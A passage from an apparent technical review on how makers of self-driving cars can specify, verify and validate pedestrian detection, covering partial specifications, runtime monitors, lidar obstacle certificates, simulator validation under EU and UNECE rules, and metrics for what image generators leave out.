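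A contract can allow for brief misses. At 20 frames a second, five missed frames in a row last a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres. The maker could accept that and require the car to start braking 3.5 metres earlier. This would help if the detector briefly loses a pedestrian, but not if it fails to recognise someone in a cardboard robot suit in any frame.

An interval model could give misses a probability, but Peper and colleagues draw a new sample of the surroundings at every time step, even though a pedestrian's clothes stay the same from frame to frame. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 3% of frames and each miss is independent of the last, the chance of ten misses in a row is less than one in a quadrillion. But if the misses happen because 3% of pedestrians wear something the detector never recognises, the chance is 3%. Engineers could model those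 pedestrians as a separate group, but to estimate the group's size they would need a survey of real streets that included people nobody had thought to put in the training data.

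## The reply from partial guarantees

Perception contracts handle errors in distance well, but not a detector that misses a pedestrian completely. Some researchers therefore prove a narrower claim and state its assumptions, rather than trying to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian. For example, a carmaker might prove that its car never drives into a stationary object taller than 30 cm, provided that the laser sensor works and the road is flat. This helps with the specification gap only if engineers can check both the claim and its assumptions without a definition of "pedestrian".

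### Rules that cover part of the concept

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, suggest writing down the parts of a concept that people can define and leaving the rest to machine learning. The result is a *partial specification*, a formal constraint that the network's inputs and outputs must always satisfy, though it doesn't determine every output.

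One kind of constraint is a necessary condition, which must be true of anything the network reports as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki's example is being less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. Another is a sufficient condition, and the network must report any object that meets it as a pedestrian. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected in the usual way and standing up. They point out that someone sitting in a wheelchair doesn't fit this description, so a network could satisfy the constraint and still miss every wheelchair user.

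Necessary conditions do little to prevent missed pedestrians. A network that never reports anyone satisfies the height rule, because it never reports anything 8 feet tall. Salay and Czarnecki make the rule more useful by using it as a fallback. When the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car treats the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall. The car will sometimes slow down for a parked motorcycle, but it will also slow down for a person detected with low confidence. The fallback doesn't help if the detector detects nothing. The rule also has exceptions, such as a carnival performer on stilts, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that it holds with high likelihood.

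Other partial specifications describe changes that should not affect the network's answer, such as moving the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow. Engineers could write a similar rule about continuity over time. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 7.5 cm between frames at 20 frames a second, so a detection that jumps five metres or vanishes in the open indicates an error. A rule that objects don't change from one kind to another would have flagged the Uber software's repeated reclassification of Elaine Herzberg. But these rules only compare the network's answers with each other, so a network that misses a wheelchair user in every frame, with and without snow, would still satisfy them.

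The sufficient condition also relies on undefined terms, because it replaces "pedestrian" with "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", which nobody can define over pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body with a jointed wire-frame figure that software can compare with an image, but existing versions learn partly from examples. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) makes a requirement exact in another way, by defining a detection as safe if the network's box strictly contains the labelled box around the pedestrian. This definition applies only where somebody has already labelled the pedestrian.

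### Requirements on the car instead of the detector

Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, recommends starting from what the whole vehicle should do. A typical requirement is that the distance between the vehicle and an obstacle stays above some limit δ throughout a run lasting τ seconds:

for all t from 0 to τ: dist(vehicle, obstacle) > δ.

This requirement doesn't refer to the network's output, so nobody has to specify the correct output for each image. Engineers can also measure how close the car came to breaking the requirement by taking the smallest value of dist − δ during a run. A value of zero or less means the car broke it. A search program can then change the scene to lower this value.

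The program searches over perhaps a dozen features of the scene, such as the time of day or where a pedestrian starts walking, rather than millions of pixel values. Seshia describes a car that should change lanes when it comes within a distance of 15 of a broken-down vehicle and its traffic cones. In one failure, the perception system read a distance of 30 as 14.5.

Engineers can use such failures to work out what to fix. Fremont and colleagues report that their search for failures in a taxiing aircraft found poor performance at certain times of day. They replaced the training set with one of the same size that covered the day better, and the failure disappeared.

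This approach also works with much larger networks than verifiers can handle. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first replaces the network with a simple stand-in. It then identifies the scenes where a wrong answer would make a safe run unsafe, and uses them to guide the search for errors in the real network. Researchers have found failures this way in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

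However, a search is still a form of testing, and it covers only the features someone has listed. If the scene program has no wheelchair users, the search will never generate a scene with one. The word "obstacle" is also easier to apply in a simulator than on a street. The simulator places every object, so it can calculate the distance to an obstacle exactly, whereas a car on a street has to detect the obstacle before it can measure the distance.

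### What the rest of the system needs from the network

A carmaker usually states safety requirements for the whole car, while its perception team measures how often the network is right. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) argues that safety cases for perception often lack an argument connecting the requirements to these measurements. Engineers can derive that connection through *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which they split the system into two parts and work out what one part must deliver for the whole to be safe.

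Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply this to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They put the controller and the aircraft's motion in one part, and the camera and a 24-layer network in the other. The argument has two premises:

1. If the network's reports satisfy an assumption A, the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of straight.
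2. The network's reports satisfy A.

To find A, they leave the camera and the network out of the analysis and let the reports take any value. Software then works backwards from the unsafe states and rules out the reports that would lead to them. The result is the *weakest* assumption that ensures safety, meaning that every safe perception system satisfies it.

The simplest version divides the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, and its heading in the same way, which gives nine possible reports. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the controller has to turn left. Three of the nine reports make it turn left, including one that wrongly puts the aircraft in the centre of the taxiway. That mistake is harmless, so the assumption allows it. Similarly, a braking system might not need its detector to distinguish a wheelchair user from a cyclist, as long as the car brakes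 for both.

The method also works with finer divisions. With 303 possible reports, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301 and took 82 seconds to compute. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove the first premise this way. They consider a formal proof of the second infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely enough.

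They suggest checking the assumption during operation instead, with a monitor that stops the system if the reports violate it. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, but it can still guarantee safety in their model because the sequence of reports determines where the aircraft goes. The modelled aircraft starts from a known position, and each command has exactly one effect. The monitor's method is close to dead reckoning. On a real taxiway, wind and uneven tyres would make that calculation drift.

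A monitor for pedestrians could not work this way, because a car can't calculate where a pedestrian is from its own steering and braking. Assume-guarantee reasoning can reduce what the maker has to show about perception, but the derived assumption, like a perception contract, would still have to include a condition such as "the network reports every pedestrian within 12 metres".

### Noticing when a guarantee no longer applies

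Stopping the system whenever an assumption fails can also make it hard to use. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated their network's errors from 11,108 images and calculated the probability that the monitor would find a violation. It approached 1 as the run grew longer, although it rose much more slowly for a more accurate network. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 would interrupt the drive about every eight minutes.

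Many monitors check whether the car is still inside its operational design domain. If the car is about to leave that domain, it switches to a fallback, such as pulling over or asking a remote operator for help. Fremont and colleagues describe keeping false-alarm rates low as a major challenge for such monitors. A car also often can't observe the quantities that define its domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that learns a monitor using only the quantities the car can observe.

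A map, a light sensor and a speedometer can easily check whether the braking system is within its limits on place, daylight and speed, but such conditions may still be too broad for a guarantee about perception. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that a neural network for taxiing aircraft estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore build a separate model of the network's errors for each condition and calculate a limit on the chance of failure for any order in which the conditions occur. A domain expert has to name the conditions and supply data for each. If the expert lists only "bright" and "dark", the result may not cover low sun on a wet surface.

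Limits on the operational design domain are harder to check when they concern people than when they concern light. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, say that a specification for pedestrian detection should cover features such as pose, clothing and occlusion, in the context of that domain. A maker could try to avoid difficult cases by limiting the domain to pedestrians in ordinary clothes. The car would then have to recognise a person in a cardboard robot suit to know that it had left its domain, which is the task the maker was trying to avoid. Excluding particular streets on carnival days would be easier, since the car could check that with a map and a calendar. But people also wear costumes on other days, and excluding streets with wheelchair users would be unfair and impractical.

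Another kind of monitor detects inputs that differ from the training data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an emergency braking system that uses radar to find objects and a neural network to recognise pedestrians. To prevent needless braking, the system must reject false detections that do "not resemble the training data". But someone in a mascot costume may not resemble the training data either. If the network correctly detects that person but the monitor rejects the image as unfamiliar, the car won't brake.

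A more cautious monitor would slow the car for unfamiliar images, but somebody still has to decide which differences matter, because how closely an image resembles the training data doesn't show whether a person is there. A new advertisement on a bus shelter changes many pixels and is harmless. A person in a cardboard robot suit might look like ordinary boxes, which may well be in the training data.

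### Detecting anything solid

The problem becomes easier if the car only has to avoid whatever is in its path. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue that collision avoidance doesn't require classification. The car avoids every obstacle exactly when it stays out of the combined area of road that obstacles occupy, and that area is the same however the obstacles are classified. In three of the four fatal crashes they list, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, the car killed a pedestrian whom the software had ignored because its classifications were unstable.

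Bansal and colleagues use lidar readings and a hand-written algorithm that separates flat ground from anything standing on it. Because the algorithm is geometric, they can analyse what it detects. The result has the form

y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm will detect any obstacle that satisfies this inequality, under stated conditions.

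Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 10 cm. The algorithm would then detect a child one metre tall up to 90 metres away, but it would detect a person lying on the road, 30 cm high, only within 20 metres. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop in 20 metres from about 64 km/h, ignoring reaction time. The maker could therefore derive a speed limit from the smallest obstacle the car has to avoid.

Engineers can replace "obstacle" with measurements more easily than "pedestrian", though both are everyday words. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the idea to air taxis. There, a laser reading counts as an obstacle if its geometric relation to nearby readings crosses set thresholds. Testers can place a box of known height at a known distance and see whether the algorithm finds it. The box doesn't have to look like a person, and a real pedestrian's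 height matters more than whether they are walking, sitting in a wheelchair or in costume.

Some things still need checking, but the list is much shorter than a list of everything pedestrians can look like. Very dark cloth reflects little laser light, dense steam may look solid, and the road may not be flat. These are questions about materials and surfaces, which engineers can answer with instruments.

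### A certificate that the road is clear

The report "nothing ahead" was a problem for perception contracts. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues require positive evidence for that report. Whenever the car's controller proposes an action, it must also produce a *perception certificate*, a set of lidar readings that supports its interpretation of the scene. A small monitor checks the certificate without interpreting the scene itself, so engineers have much less software to verify. The sensor signs each reading electronically, so the controller can't make readings up.

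The monitor makes five checks:

1. The points in each object are close enough together to belong to one thing.
2. They are moving at similar velocities.
3. Every cell in a grid covering the space ahead contains at least one reading.
4. Every point labelled as ground is at ground height.
5. No object is within the car's stopping distance, given how fast the two are moving.

The third and fourth checks deal with missed pedestrians. To report that a patch of road is empty, the controller has to provide laser readings from the road surface there. If a person is standing in the way, the laser hits the person instead, and those points are too high to be accepted as ground. The controller labels objects as cars, pedestrians and so on, but the monitor uses the labels only to distinguish ground from everything else.

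Guajardo and colleagues tried the method on four scenarios in CARLA. One was based on the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, with a bicycle crossing in front of the car. The monitor detected that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, so it would have triggered emergency braking however the controller classified the object. This is evidence that the idea can work, but the paper gives no rates of failure or false alarms. Its checks also don't allow for sensor noise or missing readings, which a real lidar would produce.

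### Where a wall and a child are different

A safety system that ignores classification tends to be overcautious. *Perception Simplex* (2022) runs a verified lidar detector alongside the main neural networks and overrides them if they miss an obstacle. Its only response is a full stop. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues report that this can make the car perform much worse even when the networks have made no mistake. In their new design, the safety layer first reports the broken limit to the main software, which can then choose another action. If that action is also unsafe, the safety layer overrides it. They prove that the final action is always safe if the safety layer's checks are sound, it always has a safe action available, and it is working within its stated conditions.

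This reduces needless stops, but it doesn't help the car predict how an object will move. A child on the kerb and a post on the kerb are both outside the car's path, so a rule about objects already in the path treats them alike. A human driver would slow down for the child. Salay and Czarnecki similarly say that knowing an object is a pedestrian is useful because a pedestrian's next movement is unpredictable.

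The car could do without this knowledge by treating every object as if it might run into the road. If something two metres from the car's path can move at 3 m/s, it can reach the path in two-thirds of a second. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 19 km/h or less. Keeping to that speed near every post, bin and parked motorcycle would make most city driving very slow. To go faster safely, the car has to distinguish objects that can move by themselves from those that can't, and the maker then needs evidence that it can do so.

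Most claims that don't need the concept of a pedestrian are therefore about physical quantities. A maker can aim to prove that the car will stop for any stationary object above a certain height, or that it won't enter a patch of road unless laser readings show that the surface is clear. These claims cover a wheelchair user or someone in a costume even if nobody thought of them in advance. The concept is still needed for claims about slowing down near children or giving way to someone waiting to cross. It also matters when the car can't avoid a collision and must choose between hitting a wall and hitting a person.

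## The reply from empirical validation

A maker that wants its car to slow down near children needs evidence that the detector recognises them. The empirical reply is that engineers can gather this evidence the way scientists do. Biologists have studied species for centuries without agreeing on what a species is. They make claims about the animals they can observe and revise the claims that fail. Similarly, engineers can test the hypothesis that their simulator covers the pedestrians on particular streets and labels them correctly, without a formal definition of a pedestrian.

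*Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception* (Rushby, 2022) gives a short history of how people have checked their models of the world. Aristotle wanted an argument that leads from observations to their explanation. The modern objection is that this runs backwards, because the world causes the observations. Galileo used the "method of regress", which is unrelated to the critics' regress argument. He reasoned from an observation to a possible cause, examined that cause, and then showed that it would produce the observation. Scientists now mostly reason forwards, using a model to predict what they will observe and then looking at the error.

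Reasoning forwards suits perception because a simulator already goes from a scene to pixels. An engineer can ask a colleague to sit in a wheelchair 20 metres from the car, enter the same scene into the simulator, and compare the predicted image with a photograph of the real scene. She knows the photograph shows a wheelchair user because she arranged the scene.

### Testing a simulator step by step

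The European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles include a detailed version of this procedure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers that use simulation as evidence of safety to document why the simulation is credible.

For the braking system, engineers would first check the simulator's code for logical errors and, where possible, compare its output with exact answers. In a simple camera model with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall and 36 metres away should appear 50 pixels tall. If the simulator draws the person 60 pixels tall, it has a bug. Engineers would also estimate numerical errors, for example by halving the simulator's time step and seeing how much the results change. They would then vary the parameters slightly to find out which affect the results most.

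Engineers next *calibrate* the simulator by adjusting parameters they can't measure directly until it agrees with real recordings. They then compare the simulator with the real world on measures such as the detection rate or the moment the car starts to brake. The maker has to justify how large a difference it will tolerate.

Engineers also estimate how uncertain the results are. The uncertainty can come from the input data, the parameters or the structure of the model, and the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches to assess the uncertainty from the model's structure. If the simulated car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian and the result could be wrong by up to 1.5 metres, the maker can count on only half a metre. Finally, the maker has to state what the simulator is for and which scenarios and parameter ranges the validation covered.

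Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that people can check code and numerical solutions with high confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. This seems right for simulated pedestrians, because a formula gives the correct height of a figure in the picture but not the correct range of coats that pedestrians should wear.

Validation also needs recordings that the engineers didn't use for calibration. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes some groundwater modellers who divided their data in two, tuned the model to the first part and tested it on the second. The test typically failed, so they adjusted the model until it matched the second part as well, which turned that part into calibration data too. Oreskes and colleagues call the result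 "forced empirical adequacy". A car maker can avoid this by collecting new recordings each time it changes the simulator in response to a failed test, but that is expensive, and engineers will be tempted to reuse the old ones.

### What a match with recordings can show

Oreskes and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They use "verify" in a stronger sense than engineers do, to mean showing that a model is true of the world. Their example is the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the writer is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false, because it didn't allow for unexpected events. Only a closed system, such as a proof in formal logic, rules out such events. Streets are open systems, and so are groundwater models, which depend on properties of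 rock that nobody has measured everywhere.

A successful prediction is also inconclusive, because a simulator can match the recordings even when it is wrong, since two errors may cancel out. Suppose it draws coats too bright and evening streets too dark. The detector might then find the same share of pedestrians in simulation as on a real street at dusk. At noon the simulated street is as bright as the real one, but the coats are still too bright, so the simulator makes the detector look better than it is.

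Even a model that fits past data well may predict badly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases, modellers had calibrated them on data from too short a period to show the full range of natural conditions.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that establishing that a model represents the real processes "is not even a theoretical possibility", a phrase Fetzer, whom they cite, had used about guaranteeing a program's performance. Barwise's answer to Fetzer applies here too, since this standard would rule out certainty about any general claim in science. Oreskes and colleagues accept that consequence without concluding that testing is useless. Models can gain *confirmation*, which comes in degrees, and a larger and more varied set of successful predictions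 makes a model more likely to be sound. Rykiel (1996) notes that some ecologists call validation essential and others call it impossible. Part of that dispute is probably about whether the word implies certainty.

For the braking system, the variety of the recordings matters more than their number. Another thousand recordings of adults on the same pavement would add little, while ten recordings of wheelchair users in the rain could show that the simulator is wrong. Failing on a whole group can also barely change the average. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and the detector misses all of them, its detection rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The detection rate in a simulator with no wheelchair users could then match the rate on the street to within any reasonable tolerance.

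### Judging an instrument by its results

When a simulator and a recording disagree, either one may be wrong. Suppose the simulator predicts that a detector will find 99% of pedestrians, but the detector finds 96% in street recordings. The people who labelled the recordings may have counted some statues as pedestrians, or the camera may have been dirty. If engineers accept only the recordings that agree with the simulator, and trust the simulator because it agrees with those recordings, the comparison has no value.

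This is the experimenters' regress, which the sociologist Harry Collins described in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. His main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists could not know whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to detect, and they needed a working detector to find that out.

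Weber's critics tried to escape the regress by sending pulses of electrical energy into the bars and checking whether the detectors registered them. Collins replied that this assumes the pulses affect a detector in the same way as gravitational waves would. He thought the data alone could not settle the dispute, and that physicists had settled it through social negotiation. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, disagreed and argued that the critics had good reasons to reject Weber's results, including those calibration tests. The philosopher Axel Gelfert later applied the regress to simulations, where the risk is greatest if researchers have no independent access to what they are simulating.

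Pedestrians are much easier to check than gravitational waves, because engineers can measure distances with a laser and look at the street themselves. These checks can be wrong too, but a mistake in the simulator doesn't make them wrong, so using them to validate the simulator isn't circular.

Collins's point about the electrical pulses still applies to track tests with dummies. A test result holds for real people only if the detector responds to them as it does to the dummy. Someone has to check that separately, and the answer could differ between detectors.

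Independent testing can also keep a maker from picking only the cases its simulator handles well. Euro NCAP (2025), which rates new cars for safety, lets makers use simulation to predict how a car will perform across a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP then selects some cells at random, obtains the maker's simulated data for them and tests the car physically. If the maker's predictions were wrong in 10% of the cells, a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong prediction about 88% of the time. This checks the grid predictions well, but it can't find a problem with a kind of pedestrian that isn't in the grid.

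Independence is easy to lose. Rushby proposes that a self-driving car should constantly predict what its own perception system will report next, and treat a large error as a warning. But in his example of a perception system that can't see red cars, the car's model of its surroundings contains none and predicts none, so there is no error until the car hits one. Another vehicle might provide an earlier clue, because it would suddenly disappear from view when it moved in front of the red car. Rushby suggests adding a second perception system with a different design and training data, or one that looks only for imminent collisions.

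A maker could create the same blind spot while validating a simulator. Labelling street recordings by hand is slow, so the maker might use its own detector to label them. If the detector misses wheelchair users, the labels won't include any, and a simulator without wheelchair users will seem to match the street. People need to look at the footage themselves, including the frames where the detector found nothing.

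### Adequate for which purpose?

Much of the argument so far has been about whether a simulator is accurate. The philosopher Wendy Parker, who has written about climate models, argued in 2009 that scientists should ask instead whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A map of the London Underground gets the distances between stations wrong but is good for planning a journey. Parker also warned that a good fit with past data is evidence of adequacy only if scientists have a reason to think that fit matters for their purpose.

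Although every simulator is false in some respect, it needs to be accurate only in the features that matter for a given test. To test whether a car brakes early enough after detecting a pedestrian, a maker needs a simulator with accurate tyres and brakes, but the colour of the pedestrian's coat hardly matters. To compare two detectors in fog, the maker needs a simulator with realistic fog. In both cases, engineers can choose recordings that test the relevant feature and ignore many other features.

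This reply helps less with the requirement to detect every pedestrian, because a simulator is adequate for proving this only if it covers every pedestrian. Validating it for that purpose therefore means showing that it has this coverage, which brings back all the earlier difficulties. A maker could choose a more modest purpose, such as estimating the detection rate for the kinds of pedestrian it has recorded, but then it has to make a more modest safety claim.

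Someone also has to choose the purpose and decide how accurate is accurate enough. Oreskes and colleagues discuss a group working on nuclear waste disposal who proposed that a model need only be "adequate" for showing compliance with federal regulations. They object that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also discuss a suggestion that, if the data are too uncertain to meet a performance criterion, modellers may replace it with a more plausible one that is still acceptable, and they ask who decides what is plausible and acceptable. A car maker shouldn't make that decision alone, because it benefits from a looser tolerance while people on the street bear much of the risk.

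The simulator can also have two conflicting purposes. Rushby points out that models in science describe how the world is, while models in engineering often prescribe how a system should be, and that confusing the two causes problems. A simulator used as the specification prescribes what the detector must do, but if an engineer also uses it as evidence about streets, it has to describe them. If the detector fails on a simulated wheelchair user, she should change the detector, unless the simulated wheelchair looks nothing like a real one, in which case she should change the simulator. She may not be able to tell which to change from the failed test alone, so she needs to compare the simulated wheelchair with a real one.

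### Measuring the gap between two models

Some researchers have tried to calculate how far a simulation can differ from the system it represents, so that they can allow for the difference in advance. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, start with a simple mathematical model of a robot and a much more detailed simulator. In each state x, and for each command u, the simple model predicts the next state f(x, u), and the simulator gives f̂(x, u). They look for a *simulation-gap function* γ with

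|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state and command, where i picks out one coordinate of the state, such as the robot's position from left to right.

They run both models on a fine grid of states and commands and record the differences. A small neural network learns to output a value at least as large as the difference at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they add a margin that depends on how quickly the difference can change from one point to the next. They estimate that rate from data, so the guarantee relies on the estimate being right.

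A controller can then use the simple model conservatively, assuming that the next state may be anywhere within γ of the predicted state. In one test, a wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The controller designed with the simple model alone hit an obstacle in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. The controller that allowed for the gap reached the target.

Real robots also behave slightly differently each time, because of sensor noise and imperfect motors. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, therefore use a version of Gazebo that includes random variation. In 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point, a controller from their earlier method, which ignored this variation, caused 44 collisions, and the new one caused none. Their theorem covers only the robot's average path,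 with a guarantee of about 96%. An average path can clear an obstacle even if some individual runs hit it, so the 1,000 runs are useful extra evidence.

These results bound the difference between two models. To see what remains, write r(x, u) for the next state of the real robot. Then, in each coordinate,

|r − f| ≤ |r − f̂| + |f̂ − f|.

The gap function bounds the last term. The other term on the right is the difference between the real robot and the detailed simulator, and both papers assume it is small. Sangeerth and Jagtap say the controller will transfer to the real world if the simulator closely resembles reality. Both papers leave measurements on real systems to future work.

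They had good reason to start with a simulator. In the 2025 robot test, every position had to lie within about 1 cm of a sampled one, and the commands had to be sampled about as finely. On a square grid, that comes to about 470 million trials of 0.3 seconds each, which would take one real robot about four and a half years.

Engineers could use a coarser grid and accept a wider gap. But a complete set of measurements would still cover only the listed states and commands. The margin between grid points works because a robot halfway between two positions behaves much like a robot at either of them. A wheelchair user isn't halfway between two people on foot, so a detector's results for people on foot don't limit how badly it can do with wheelchair users.

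### What regulators require

The EU regulation was still in force in 2026. In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for automated valet parking but left the provisions on simulation credibility unchanged.

Those provisions are fairly thorough about fidelity, meaning how closely the simulator agrees with reality in the cases the maker tests. The maker must define its measures, justify its tolerances and show that the simulator meets them. It must also record which data it used and which version of the simulator produced each result. The approval authority reviews this documentation and may run its own physical tests.

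The regulation mentions coverage too, but it is much less clear about what would count as evidence for it. The maker's validation scenarios must cover the simulator's operational design domain "to the maximum possible extent". The selection must also be good enough that the simulator will perform the same way in scenarios that weren't selected. This is a claim about untested cases, and the regulation doesn't specify how to establish it.

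The definition of an operational design domain adds to the difficulty because it lists restrictions on the environment, geography, time of day, traffic and roads, but doesn't specifically include people's appearance. A maker could therefore test its simulator on every kind of street at every hour of the day, always with ordinary pedestrians, and argue that it had covered the domain. The regulation also suggests measuring how many combinations of parameters the maker has tried, but a simulator with no wheelchair parameter could still score 100%.

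Physical tests provide some protection, since a maker can't get approval through simulation alone. The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, where relevant to the car's domain. In some, a pedestrian target stands in the lane, crosses it at 5 km/h or swerves within it. Others use a cyclist target or obstacles such as a dustbin or a fallen bicycle. The minimum list doesn't include a wheelchair user, although the authority can request extra scenarios within the domain.

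The rules also cover scenarios that makers miss. If a maker changes its system to deal with a serious, newly discovered safety problem, it has to report this within a month and describe any scenarios it had not foreseen. Such reports should improve later simulators, but the maker may learn of a missing scenario only after a dangerous event on the road.

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A companion regulation, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires makers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing.

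In the meeting notes in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after deployment than on strict tests with pass marks. This lets an assessor ask why a simulator has no wheelchair users, which a fixed list of tests might not do, but the protection depends on the assessor thinking to ask. UNECE planned to use a September 2026 meeting to discuss guidance on what evidence makers should provide.

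The drafters also had to decide what counts as a road user. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, an animal welfare group, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some other experts questioned whether a car should then have to respond to insects, and they agreed to discuss the proposal further in July, after the vote on the regulation.

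## Can anyone measure which real cases a generative model leaves out?

European rules call for makers to validate a simulator across as much of its domain as possible, but give no method for measuring what it leaves out. Since about 2018, researchers who develop image generators have tried to measure this by comparing a generator's pictures with real ones. A maker of braking systems would want a list of what is missing, such as wheelchair users or people in costumes, but most existing measures give only a percentage.

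### Why rare cases go missing

Often the training data simply don't include them. Suppose a certain kind of pedestrian appears in one street image out of 100,000, and a maker trains a generator on 10,000 images picked at random. The chance that none of them shows this kind of pedestrian is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

The maker would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one such pedestrian. Video would take more frames, because neighbouring frames show the same people. If each such pedestrian stays in view for 100 frames, a recording of 10,000 consecutive frames has about a 99.9% chance of including none.

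A GAN, the kind of generator in the taxiing study, can also lose cases that its training data do include. Researchers call this *mode collapse* or mode dropping, a mode being a cluster of similar examples. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) gives one likely cause, which is that GAN training can amount to reducing a lopsided measure of error, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is how often x occurs in the real images and q(x) is how often the generator produces it, this measure is

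KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

Suppose 99.9% of the real images show people on foot and 0.1% show wheelchair users, and the generator draws only people on foot. The sum is then log(1/0.999), or about 0.001, compared with 0 for a perfect generator. But if one generated image in 1,000 showed something that never occurs in the real images, the sum would be infinite. Training of this kind therefore does little to discourage a generator from leaving out rare cases, although it strongly discourages images unlike any real ones.

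*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) found that variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, are less prone to mode collapse than GANs but produce worse pictures. Many methods other than GANs average an error over all the training pictures, so leaving something out raises it. But a kind of pedestrian that appears in one picture in 1,000 contributes only about a thousandth of that average.

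People also remove variety on purpose. Extreme values of the latent variables tend to give odd pictures, so users often restrict the range, which researchers call truncation. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) points out that the pictures researchers publish almost always come from a truncated generator. Truncation doesn't always improve quality. In a test on handwritten digits, *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that it lowered a score for variety from 0.411 to 0.291 and left the score for quality almost unchanged. The taxiing generator was also truncated, with its latent variables restricted to between −0.8 and 0.8.

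### Precision, recall and coverage

Developers of driving-video generators usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, they run real and generated images through a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*. They then compare the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the two sets of features:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

Here r stands for real and g for generated, and a lower score is better. On nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists scores from 52.6 to 4.0, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) reports 7.04.

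A low FID is weak evidence that a generator covers rare cases. If wheelchair users make up 0.1% of the real images and the generator never produces them, the mean moves by only a thousandth of the difference between the average wheelchair image and the average of the rest. FID squares this shift, which leaves a millionth of the squared difference. FID can also miss larger losses. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that a generator of everyday objects got good FID scores for lemons and broccoli even though it missed much of the variety in both.

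They therefore calculate two scores. *Precision* is the share of generated images that look realistic, and *recall* is the share of real images that the generator could reproduce. Let x₁, …, x_N be the features of the real images and y₁, …, y_M those of the generated ones. Around each generated image, they draw a sphere whose radius rₖ(yⱼ) is the distance to its k-th nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as reproducible if it falls inside any of these spheres:

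recall = (1/N) × number of xᵢ with ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ rₖ(yⱼ) for some j.

For precision, they swap the two sets, drawing the spheres around the real images and counting the generated images that fall inside:

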